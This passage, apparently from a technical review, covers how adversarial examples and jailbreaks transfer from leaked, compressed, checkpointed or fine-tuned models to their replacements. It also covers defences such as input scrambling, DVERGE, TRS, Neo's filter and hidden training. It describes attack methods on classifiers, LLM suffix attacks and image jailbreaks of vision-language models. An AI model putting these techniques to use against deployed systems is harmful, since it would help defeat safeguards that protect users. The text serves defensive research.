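An attacker without the key doesn't know which bytes the network will receive after a given change to the file. In a standard AES round, one changed input byte alters four of the 16 output bytes, and after two rounds it alters all of them. The network also has to learn from the scrambled bytes, so the number of rounds is a compromise. Accuracy dropped significantly with more rounds, and full encryption would make the model oversensitive to single-bit changes.

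The owner scrambles every block separately with the same key, so identical blocks still match after scrambling, and a network can still learn the fixed sequences that mark many file types. The researchers also tried a mode of AES in which each block affects the blocks after it, but it reduced accuracy too much.

The defence was tested with 512 substitutes, trained with different keys, seeds and samples of the data, and with changes computed to fool all of them at once. The attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Against a model that differed only in its seed, an attacker with one substitute had succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes. Some of the successes against the defended model may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also made it fail.

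The ensemble was smaller than the largest one used against the hidden block positions, so the two defences did not face equally strong attackers. Still, it seems unlikely that eight times as many substitutes would have defeated the scrambling, because a random 128-bit key almost never resembles the real key, whereas random block positions often overlap with the real ones.

This experiment also bears on repeated leaks, although the researchers did not design it for that. If the owner chose a new key and retrained after each leak, an attacker with 512 leaked versions would be in much the same position as the attacker in the test. The leaked versions would share more training data with the replacement than the substitutes did, so adversarial examples might transfer somewhat better.

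One round adds less than a microsecond per file, and three rounds add less than a millisecond. The defence has other limits:

- Anyone who obtains both the key and the parameters has white-box access again.
- An attacker who can query the private model directly achieves a higher success rate than one who relies on transfer.
- Adversarial examples from entirely unrelated models might still transfer.
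- One round of AES is too weak to keep a message secret. It is adequate here only because attackers see the model's decision and never the scrambled bytes.

Nasr and colleagues think the scrambling reduces accuracy only slightly because file types have very different patterns. They are unsure whether it would work for tasks that depend on subtler patterns.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned models

Two versions of a model differ much less when the second is made by training the first further than when it is trained from scratch. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked each final model with adversarial examples made on its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs. For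 comparison, they attacked it with examples made on three models trained the same way from different random seeds.

Transfer was measured as the number of adversarial examples that fooled the target divided by the number that fooled the source. (The paper states the inverse ratio, but then a higher value would mean worse transfer.) The ratio was above 0.93 for every checkpoint, and higher than for the models with other seeds. The same held for a comparison of the loss that the examples caused on the two models.

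Perturbations also remained useful over longer periods. Zheng and colleagues ran an attack that took one step per epoch, starting each step from the previous epoch's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs produced as high a loss as a 12-step attack computed entirely on the final model. On MNIST, 40 epochs matched 35 steps. They warn that parameters change drastically early in training, so perturbations from the first epochs are of little use later.

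Hong and colleagues looked at a longer gap. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for another 200 epochs, saved it every ten epochs and used the saved models to attack the original. To score the attacks they used the relative fooling rate,

$$\frac{A_0 - A_{\text{source}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{target}}},$$

where $A_0$ is the target's accuracy on unmodified images and the other two terms are its accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the source and on the target itself. A score of 1 means that the transferred attack does as much damage as a white-box attack.

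During fine-tuning, the score of the one-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.54, while the score of a ten-step PGD attack stayed at about 1.0. An owner who had tested only the one-step attack would have concluded that fine-tuning helped a good deal. The experiment used the newer model to attack the older one, whereas an attacker with a leaked older model would use it to attack the newer one. But PGD was still strong in the white-box setting after 200 epochs, so there is little reason to expect much protection in that direction.

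### Compressed copies

A compressed model can be the source of an attack, if a company publishes a small version and keeps the full one private, or the target, if the company replaces a leaked full model with a compressed one. Hong and colleagues studied the first case with six ways of producing a small model. The table gives part of their results for a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the average number of queries for an attack that combines the source's gradients with queries to the target.

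| Source model | One-step attack | Ten-step PGD | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Copy quantised to 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 |
| Pruned copy, about half the weights removed | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15 |
| ResNet-18 distilled from the target | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 |
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 |
| MobileNetV2 trained from scratch | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 |
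| SqueezeNet trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1,508 |

The quantised copy was as useful to an attacker as the target itself. Quantising to 8 bits allows 256 values for each weight, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.2% of the range. The pruned copy was almost as useful on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it scored only 0.77 under PGD, close to the 0.74 of a newly trained ResNet-50, and its results varied a lot between runs.

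The fifth row, the baseline for ordinary retraining, has a score of 0.66, which means that the transferred attack did about two thirds as much damage as a white-box attack. Retraining also raised the number of queries from 14 to 864 and lowered the share of images on which the query attack succeeded from 100% to 82%. Without any source model, the attack averaged 3,047 queries and succeeded on 28% of images. Retraining therefore clearly hinders the attack, but an attacker who has the old version still does far better than one with no source model.

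Two commercial services gave opposite results. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced a small model functionally identical to the server's, and attacks transferred almost every time. Google's AutoML Vision gave scores of only 0.14 for the one-step attack and 0.10 for PGD. Hong and colleagues could not compute exact gradients on the downloaded AutoML model, and the service accepted only images with whole-number pixel values, so rounding may have removed part of each perturbation. The low scores may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to differences between the models.

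In most other studies too, compression alone did little to prevent transfer. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023), attacks from a ResNet-50 worked about as well on pruned models as on the originals. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes an early experiment in which stronger compression made transfer only marginally harder. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), visible patches made on a ResNet-56 fooled a 2-bit VGG-19, whose weights can each take only four values, 71% of the time. This is an easier test for the attacker, though, because a patch isn't limited to imperceptible changes.

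The evidence on quantisation is less consistent for small perturbations. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested single perturbations that each work on many images. On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on the full model caused error rates of 67% or more on quantised models, while those computed on quantised models had a limited effect on the full model. In *David and Goliath* (2024), transfer from full-precision models to 16-bit and 8-bit ones depended heavily on the attack and the model. On one of its tasks, PGD affected all three precisions similarly, but several other attacks did not.

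*David and Goliath* attributes the poor transfer to misaligned gradients, since the measured cosine between the full and quantised models' gradients was zero on two of three tasks. That figure may be misleading, because software has to approximate the quantised model's gradient. A quantised network's output changes in small jumps and is flat in between, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. A poor approximation would give a cosine near zero even if the two decision boundaries almost coincided. It would also explain why attacks computed on a quantised model sometimes transfer badly.

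*Breaking TinyML* (2026) avoids this problem by computing attacks on ordinary networks trained to imitate the quantised network. These attacks transferred equally well to 8-bit hardware and to full-precision models. The paper also states that its attack is less effective on full-precision models, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

### Updates that reopen old weaknesses

An update can also make a previously safe input vulnerable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the old model classifies correctly and the new one doesn't. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extended this measure to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input for which no allowed perturbation fools the old model but at least one fools the new model.

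One study compared seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 2,000 test images, computing new attacks against each model with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable.

Their figures also let us calculate the share of images that stopped being vulnerable. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ be the shares vulnerable before and after the update, and $r$ the share that became vulnerable. Then $v_{\text{new}} - r$ is the share vulnerable in both versions, and $v_{\text{old}} - (v_{\text{new}} - r)$ is the share the update fixed. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. Images that a model misclassifies without any attack count as vulnerable. The models run from M1, the least robust, to M7.

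| Update | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after | Newly vulnerable | Fixed | Vulnerable in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% | 34.35% |
| M1 to M5 | 44.15% | 40.65% | 5.40% | 8.90% | 35.25% |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 4.95% | 8.90% | 31.75% |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% | 33.45% |

The first update produced a net improvement of only 0.9 points, but results changed for 13.5% of the images. Even so, 83% of the images that were vulnerable before remained vulnerable. If the two models' weaknesses were independent, about 17% of all images would be vulnerable in both, but the actual figure is twice that. These models differ in architecture and training method, so an owner can't expect even a substantial redesign to change which inputs are easy to attack.

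The 83% is only an upper bound on transfer, because the two versions may fail on the same image under different perturbations.

Angioni and colleagues tried to reduce the flips by fine-tuning the new model with adversarial training and a penalty. The penalty keeps the new model's logits close to the old model's on adversarial examples that the old model classified correctly. In the ten updates they chose, the average share of newly vulnerable images fell only from 4.9% to 4.7%. The original method, designed for ordinary mistakes, reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.6 points but raised the vulnerable share by 15 points, since it has no adversarial training.

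The goal of avoiding new mistakes partly conflicts with protection against leaks, because it pulls the new version towards the old one, and an owner who fears a leak wants the two to differ. The penalty applies only where the old model was right, so it doesn't directly copy the old model's weaknesses. It could still align the two models' gradients, but the study did not measure whether attacks transfer between them.

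In malware detection, an attacker may be able to evade an updated detector by reusing old malware or changing it slightly, without computing an adversarial example. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update and misses afterwards. *More Is Never Less* (2026) retrains its detectors every month and measures each month's model separately, because robustness may change with every update. It counts an evasion only if the detector flagged the file before the attacker modified it.

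Text classifiers show how hard such changes are to predict. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. For one final dataset, an attack succeeded 25.4% of the time on a model without the earlier fine-tuning, and 19.0% or 33.0% of the time with it, depending on which dataset came first. For a different attack, the rates were 66.7%, 66.2% and 64.1%, in the same order. The model most vulnerable to the first attack was therefore the least vulnerable to the second, though only by a small margin.

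### Language and vision-language models

Fine-tuning a released language model makes existing attacks less successful, but mostly the same attacks still work best. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested a released model called Laya and several fine-tuned versions. Across five groups of text attacks, average success was 55.8% on the released model, 31.2% on one fine-tuned version, 29.5% on the same version trained with another seed, and 21.6% on a multilingual version.

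Across 45 attack conditions, success rates on the released model and on the first fine-tuned version had a rank correlation of 0.95, so an attacker could use the public model to choose which attacks to try on a company's private version. But a rank correlation measures only order. It would be 1 even if fine-tuning halved every success rate, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular attack transfers. The average success rate was only 2.7% on a version whose fine-tuning data included attack examples, though that figure comes from a single training run.

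Comparisons of successive commercial releases are less informative. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tested attacks optimised for Llama 2 on two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One kind of attack succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4, and another succeeded 7.5% and 9.5% of the time. GPT-4 was no harder to attack, but differences of two points or less are too small to show that it was easier. Llama 2 is also not an earlier version of either target, so these rates don't measure what an attacker gains from having a target's predecessor.

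Newer releases can be harder to attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) tested attacks on the same model they were computed on. Attacks made for one request worked on other requests far less often with Llama 3.2 than with Llama 2. An attack computed on Llama 2 could therefore fail on Llama 3.2 just because the newer model is harder to attack, even if the two models share weaknesses.

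The most direct measurements between related versions come from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed images that make these models give harmful answers and tested them on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the models they were computed on but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image-processing network or the same language model. Computing the images on eight models at once did not improve transfer.

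The researchers then tried models much more similar to the source, all of which started from identical parameters and differed from the source in one detail of training. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and useful the answers were, and the images scored about 87.5% on the source.

| How the target differed from the source | Rating without attack | Rating under attack |
|---|---|---|
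| Additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three epochs of training instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Training in two stages instead of one | not given | no transfer |

The attack kept roughly a third to three fifths of its gain on the source after training on the extra data, and about a sixth after two more epochs. Checkpoints at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs were easier to attack than those at two and three. The effect declined much faster than Zheng and colleagues found between neighbouring epochs. The two results may be compatible, because the source had trained for only one epoch, when parameters are probably still changing quickly.

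In two-stage training, engineers first train only the connector that passes image information to the language model, and then train both together. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the connector largely determines whether an attack transfers, and that attacks overfit because there are so many possible images, about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ at the size they used. The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer even though an ordinary ImageNet photograph has around $10^{185{,}000}$ allowed versions within a budget of 8/255.

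The protection largely disappeared when the attacker had several closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked each of nine such models using one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with more sources for every target except the two-stage model, which resisted even the attack built on all eight. For the other targets, the ratings came close to the maximum with eight sources. Most of these tests favour the attacker because the sources included checkpoints that had trained for longer than the target, whereas an attacker who collects leaked versions has only earlier ones. The three-epoch checkpoint is a fairer test, since none of its sources had trained for more epochs, and it too was easier to attack with more sources.

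## Training versions that share fewer weaknesses

An owner can also train each version to resist attacks computed on the others. The first methods trained a fixed set of models together. Later methods produce versions one at a time, which suits an owner who doesn't know how many versions will leak.

### Training a fixed set of models together

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start from the idea that networks share attacks because they learn the same fragile features. They take two unrelated training images, $x$ and $x_s$, and look for a third image within a small budget of $x_s$ that model $i$ processes as if it were $x$:

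$$z_i = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big\| a_i(z) - a_i(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $a_i$ stands for the activations in one of model $i$'s layers. To a person, $z_i$ looks like $x_s$, but it contains the fragile features that model $i$ associates with $x$. DVERGE then trains every other model to give $z_i$ the visible label $y_s$. Model $j$ minimises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} L(\theta_j, z_i, y_s),$$

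and the models take turns, one training step each per batch. A model can still use fragile features, provided they differ from the ones the other models use. This is why three DVERGE models together were 91.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for ordinary models and 77.2% for adversarially trained ones.

With three small ResNets and an attack budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one model also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under an earlier method. Training the ResNets took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, while training three ordinary networks took one hour.

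Transfer was harder to prevent in larger ensembles. In one ensemble of five, 79% of attacks on the second model fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. The 79% is for that pair alone, although Ding and colleagues cite it as DVERGE's transfer rate for five models. It also comes from an ensemble trained with $\varepsilon = 0.07$, whereas Yang and colleagues chose 0.05 for ensembles of five because it gave lower transfer.

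*TRS* (2021) works on the gradients instead. It penalises similarity between the models' loss gradients, and it also penalises models whose gradients change quickly as the input changes. To see why the second penalty is necessary, suppose an attacker takes a step $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ along the source's gradient $\hat g$. If the target's gradient is $g$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the target's loss rises by at most

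$$\delta \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2 .$$

When the two gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large. With a budget of 1, the loss could rise by 5 if $\beta$ is 10, but only by 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Two jagged decision boundaries can lie close together while the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Smoothness alone doesn't prevent transfer either, since attacks transfer very reliably between smooth models whose gradients point the same way.

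These methods are poorly suited to repeated leaks, because neither includes a way to add a model after training. TRS is also slow. When Ding and colleagues used it to train eight models on CIFAR-10, each pass through the data took more than 100 minutes. On their two other tasks, a pass took over 16 hours and training did not converge.

Shan and colleagues used TRS to train successive versions of a model and counted how many leaks an owner could withstand, meaning that attacks on the next version succeeded no more than 20% of the time. The average was below one on all four image tasks. TRS also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 84%, from about 92% for a standard model.

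### Random hidden data and an input filter

Shan and colleagues concluded that some attacks would always transfer, so they built their system, Neo, to detect them. Neo still trains different versions, because detection depends on the versions having different loss surfaces.

For each version and each label, Neo generates extra training images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. The GAN used in the experiments produced faces. Neo chooses a random region of the GAN's input space and gives all the resulting faces the same label, such as "lorry". It then trains a new network from scratch on the original data plus these faces. An extra loss term trains the network to represent the faces and the real lorries similarly, so that an attacker can't easily separate the two.

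The random images alone did little to stop attacks. Without the filter, attacks computed on leaked versions succeeded against the next version 86.6% of the time on average.

The filter uses the fact that an attack fits the leaked model better than the new one. For an input that the new version labels $\hat y$, it computes

$$\Delta(x) = \max_j \big[ L(\theta_{\text{new}}, x, \hat y) - L(\theta_j, x, \hat y) \big],$$

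where $j$ runs over the leaked versions. Ordinary images have about the same loss on every version, so $\Delta$ is near zero. An attack has a very low loss on the leaked models and usually a higher one on the new version, even when it succeeds there. The owner sets the threshold from ordinary images. In most of the experiments, 5% of them exceeded it.

A simplified calculation shows when this works. Suppose both models use a squared loss, and near the adversarial example their scores differ by a constant $D$. If the attacker has reduced the leaked model's loss to at most $\gamma$, its error $r$ is no larger than $\sqrt\gamma$, and the gap between the losses is

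$$(r + D)^2 - r^2 = D^2 + 2Dr \;\geq\; D\,(D - 2\sqrt{\gamma}) .$$

The gap grows as the versions differ more and as the attacker optimises harder. Neo detected two slower, more thorough attacks more often than it detected PGD.

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task. An attack built on several leaked versions fits each of them less closely. On CIFAR-10, the average $\Delta$ for PGD fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven, and the filter then caught 81% of attacks. If the leaked model is almost certain of the label, the new version gives that label a probability of about 20% after one leak and 55% after seven. By the 20% criterion, an owner could withstand between 7.1 and 10.9 leaks on average, depending on the task and the attack.

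The filter has costs that these averages leave out:

- A 5% false positive rate means that a service with 10,000 legitimate inputs a day would flag about 500 of them. With no false positives allowed, the number of survivable leaks on the four tasks fell to around four.
- Every input has to go through all the leaked models. After seven leaks, a CIFAR-10 prediction took 35 milliseconds instead of 5.
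- The server has to store every leaked version, so an attacker who breaks in for the first time after seven leaks gets all of them at once.

### Hidden training

Ding and colleagues also add extra training images, but choose them so that fewer attacks transfer in the first place. Their method, hidden training, protects one class at a time, which is the label the attacker wants the model to return.

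1. Train an ordinary model on the task data. Its internal activations give each image a feature vector.
2. Choose a feature point $h$ away from the task data. The algorithm takes the feature vector of a real image, multiplies it by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and keeps the result if it is far enough from the average of that image's class. A point too far out may not correspond to any possible image.
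3. Generate 2,000 images with a GAN and change each one, with no limit on the perturbation, until its feature vector is close to $h$. This takes up to 100 steps.
4. Label the images as the protected class and add enough of them to equal 20% of that class's training data. For CIFAR-10 this is 1,000 images in a training set of 50,000.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the combined data, with the same architecture.
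6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other feature points to build a pool of 50 candidates.
7. After each leak, compute an ensemble attack on all the leaked versions, run it against every remaining candidate, and deploy the one it fools least often.

The added images give each version its own features for the protected class. A targeted attack on one version may then rely on features that other versions haven't learned. Ding and colleagues use one feature point per class because they expect several points to pull the boundary in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

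Three measures of the distance between versions' feature points showed no meaningful correlation with either transfer or accuracy. If versions with distant points had shared fewer attacks, an owner could have chosen the points in advance and trained only the versions needed. The owner therefore can't use the linear theory behind the method to choose a point for a neural network, and has to train the candidates and test them.

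Training the pool takes the most time. On CIFAR-10, training 50 candidates takes 29 minutes per pass through the data, or nearly ten hours for the 20 passes used, compared with about 12 minutes for one ordinary model. The skin-lesion pool takes about 46 hours. The owner can train the pool before any leak, so that a replacement is ready at once, and can extend it later. Choosing the next version takes less than 15 minutes.

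### Results across eight versions

Ding and colleagues built a sequence of eight versions for each of three tasks. The table gives the settings, the accuracy on unmodified images, and the average rate at which attacks on one version fooled another.

| Task | Labels | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, hidden training | Mean directional transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
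| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.05 | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | 1,283 | 0.25 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

Hidden training reduces accuracy very little. On skin lesions it even raised accuracy, probably because the extra images act as augmentation when data are scarce. The low 2% rate for faces may come partly from the task, since a targeted attack has to produce one particular name out of 1,283, which is difficult on any unfamiliar model.

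Attacks built on several versions together were much more successful. The next table gives CIFAR-10 success rates for attacks that had fooled at least one leaked version and for those that had fooled all of them (the cautious attacker). The last two columns show the rates with Neo's filter added.

| Version attacked | Leaked versions | Fooled at least one | Fooled all | At least one, with filter | All, with filter |
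|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 8 | 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

The protection is excellent after one leak, but more than half of the attacks succeed after four. By version 8, 75.2% succeed, or 22.5% with the filter. The greedy search chose version 8 from the 43 remaining candidates because the ensemble attack fooled it least often, so the others would presumably have done worse. Under Shan and colleagues' 20% criterion, hidden training alone survives one leak, and the filter extends this to about four.

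Caution helps little because about 90% of the ensemble attacks fooled every leaked version. That share is barely consistent with the table, because if 90% of attacks succeed 84% of the time and all the others fail, the overall success rate would still be 75.6%. The two columns may therefore come from separate batches of attacks.

The alternatives did worse on CIFAR-10. With Neo's random images and no filter, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on every version after the second, and 99.9% of the time on version 8. New random seeds, a new order of the training data and TRS also gave higher compound transfer than hidden training. The methods ranked the same with a VGG-16 network and with two other attacks.

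Which part of the method produces the gain is less clear. Hidden training differs from Neo in how it makes the extra images and how it chooses between the resulting models, and no reported experiment uses versions picked at random from the pool of 50. One result suggests the images matter a lot. Ding and colleagues picked one candidate with low average transfer and attacked the other 49 with adversarial examples made on it. Without any search for the best sequence, the success rate was below 40% on all 49 and below 20% on 25 of them.

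The results with the filter also conflict with earlier ones. Shan and colleagues report that Neo's filter caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10 after seven leaks. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the filter reduced the success rate against Neo's eighth version only from 99.9% to 56.1%, blocking 44% of the otherwise successful attacks. It blocked 70% of such attacks against the eighth hidden-trained version.

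Ding worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of Neo is unlikely, but the settings differ. The earlier study added hidden images to every class and trained for 100 passes, while the later one protected a single class and trained for 20. The later paper gives no false positive rate for the filter. Hidden training did better than Neo under equal conditions, but the original Neo results, taken at face value, are about as good as those for hidden training with the filter.

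### Low pairwise transfer is not enough

On CIFAR-10, an attack on one version fooled another 19% of the time on average, yet an attack on seven versions fooled the eighth 75% of the time. The linear example from earlier shows how both can be true. Suppose every version's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with every other's, and an attack needs a cosine above 0.3 to fool the new version. Averaging $n$ gradients gives a cosine with the new one of

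| Leaked versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the new version | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Pairwise transfer is zero here, and so is transfer from any two or three versions. An attack on four versions succeeds every time.

An attack built on a single version exploits whatever weakness is easiest, and hidden training gives that version an easy weakness that the others lack. An attack that has to fool seven versions at once must exploit a weakness that all seven share. The eighth version probably has that weakness too, because it was trained on the same task with the same photographs. On this explanation, hidden training hides the shared weaknesses from an attacker who has only one version, but doesn't remove them.

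Shan and colleagues saw something similar when they adapted another defence, which plants a different "trapdoor" in each version to lure attacks towards a recognisable pattern. The adapted defence survived fewer than two leaks on average. They explain that a joint attack on several versions tends to use features they share and so avoids the trapdoors.

The DVERGE results support the same conclusion. The three networks shared only 3% to 6% of their attacks, but an attacker who knew all three could reduce the accuracy of their combined prediction from 91.3% to 2.2% with a budget of 0.03. Fooling the combined prediction is somewhat easier than fooling each network separately, since the attacker only has to change the average. Yang and colleagues also tried 30 attacks per image computed on ordinary networks outside the set, and at least one succeeded on about 44% of the images that the set had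 originally classified correctly.

That last result matters to an owner whose first leaked model was ordinary. Ding and colleagues took all eight versions from the hidden-trained pool and don't report how well attacks on the original model transfer to them. An ordinary model has no hidden features to distract the attacker, so attacks on it might transfer better.

### Attackers who use the same method

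Hidden training also depends on the attacker using only the leaked versions. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reconstruct the replacement, because the pool contains many suitable candidates. But an attacker could manage without an exact copy by choosing their own feature points, training substitutes in the same way, and adding them to the ensemble. The greedy search would give no direct protection against attacks that use these substitutes, since it tests candidates only against attacks on the owner's leaked versions. Ding and colleagues did not test this attack.

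Related experiments suggest it would help the attacker. Yang and colleagues compared attacks built on ordinary ensembles with attacks built on separate ensembles trained with DVERGE. The table gives the remaining accuracy at a budget of 0.03. An image counts as correct only if every attack on it failed.

| DVERGE models in the target | Unmodified images | Attacks built on ordinary models | Attacks built on other DVERGE models |
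|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 91% | 51.0% | 23.8% |
| 5 | about 92% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| 8 | about 91% | 65.0% | 32.0% |

Knowing the method let the attacker roughly halve the remaining accuracy without any of the target's parameters. Nasr and colleagues found that extra substitutes also helped attackers against Magika.

Neo held up better against a similar attacker. Shan and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training data, the GAN and all the leaked versions. The attacker first tried to make each leaked model unlearn its hidden images, then retrained it with new ones. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average number of survivable PGD leaks from 7.1 to 5.4. On skin lesions, the attack did worse than the standard one because the retrained models had become too different from the real ones.

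The difference may come from the data. In the DVERGE test, the attacker could train full copies. When Neo's attackers tried to train substitutes from scratch by querying the leaked models, fewer than 2% of the attacks on skin lesions and ImageNet transferred. An owner whose training data are rare and private is therefore better protected than one whose data resemble a public collection.

Stronger attack methods could also raise the success rates. When attackers randomly altered the image at each step, for example by resizing it, the number of leaks Neo could survive fell by up to one.

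### Other classes, larger tasks and later work

The main experiments protect a single class, which is enough for a moderation system where every attacker wants the label "permitted", but not for face recognition, where an attacker might want to pass for any of 1,283 people. Protecting three CIFAR-10 classes instead of one raised the attack success rate against version 8 from 75.2% to 85.8% without the filter, and from 22.5% to 27.0% with it. Ding and colleagues call the results similar, but the share of attacks that fail without the filter fell from about 25% to 14%. They did not report a test that protected all ten classes.

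They also did not try ImageNet, because training a pool of 50 models would have taken too much compute. Neo needs only one new model per leak, so it could be run on ImageNet, where it withstood 7.5 PGD leaks on average. Scale is therefore more of a problem for the search than for hidden images in general.

No later study seems to have tested hidden training directly. Papers from 2025 and 2026 instead examine how attacks transfer from adversarially trained models, which an owner might also deploy. Fenaux and colleagues picked one defended CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used each one to attack all the other defended models. For all nine attack methods, the correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't show whether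 a more robust version would do less harm if it leaked.

In a 2026 study of robustness-trained defences, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. The rate was highest, at 95.6%, on the undefended Swin transformer of the same size. They warn that this test setting can overstate transfer. Still, an owner who replaced a leaked robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture would be taking a considerable risk.
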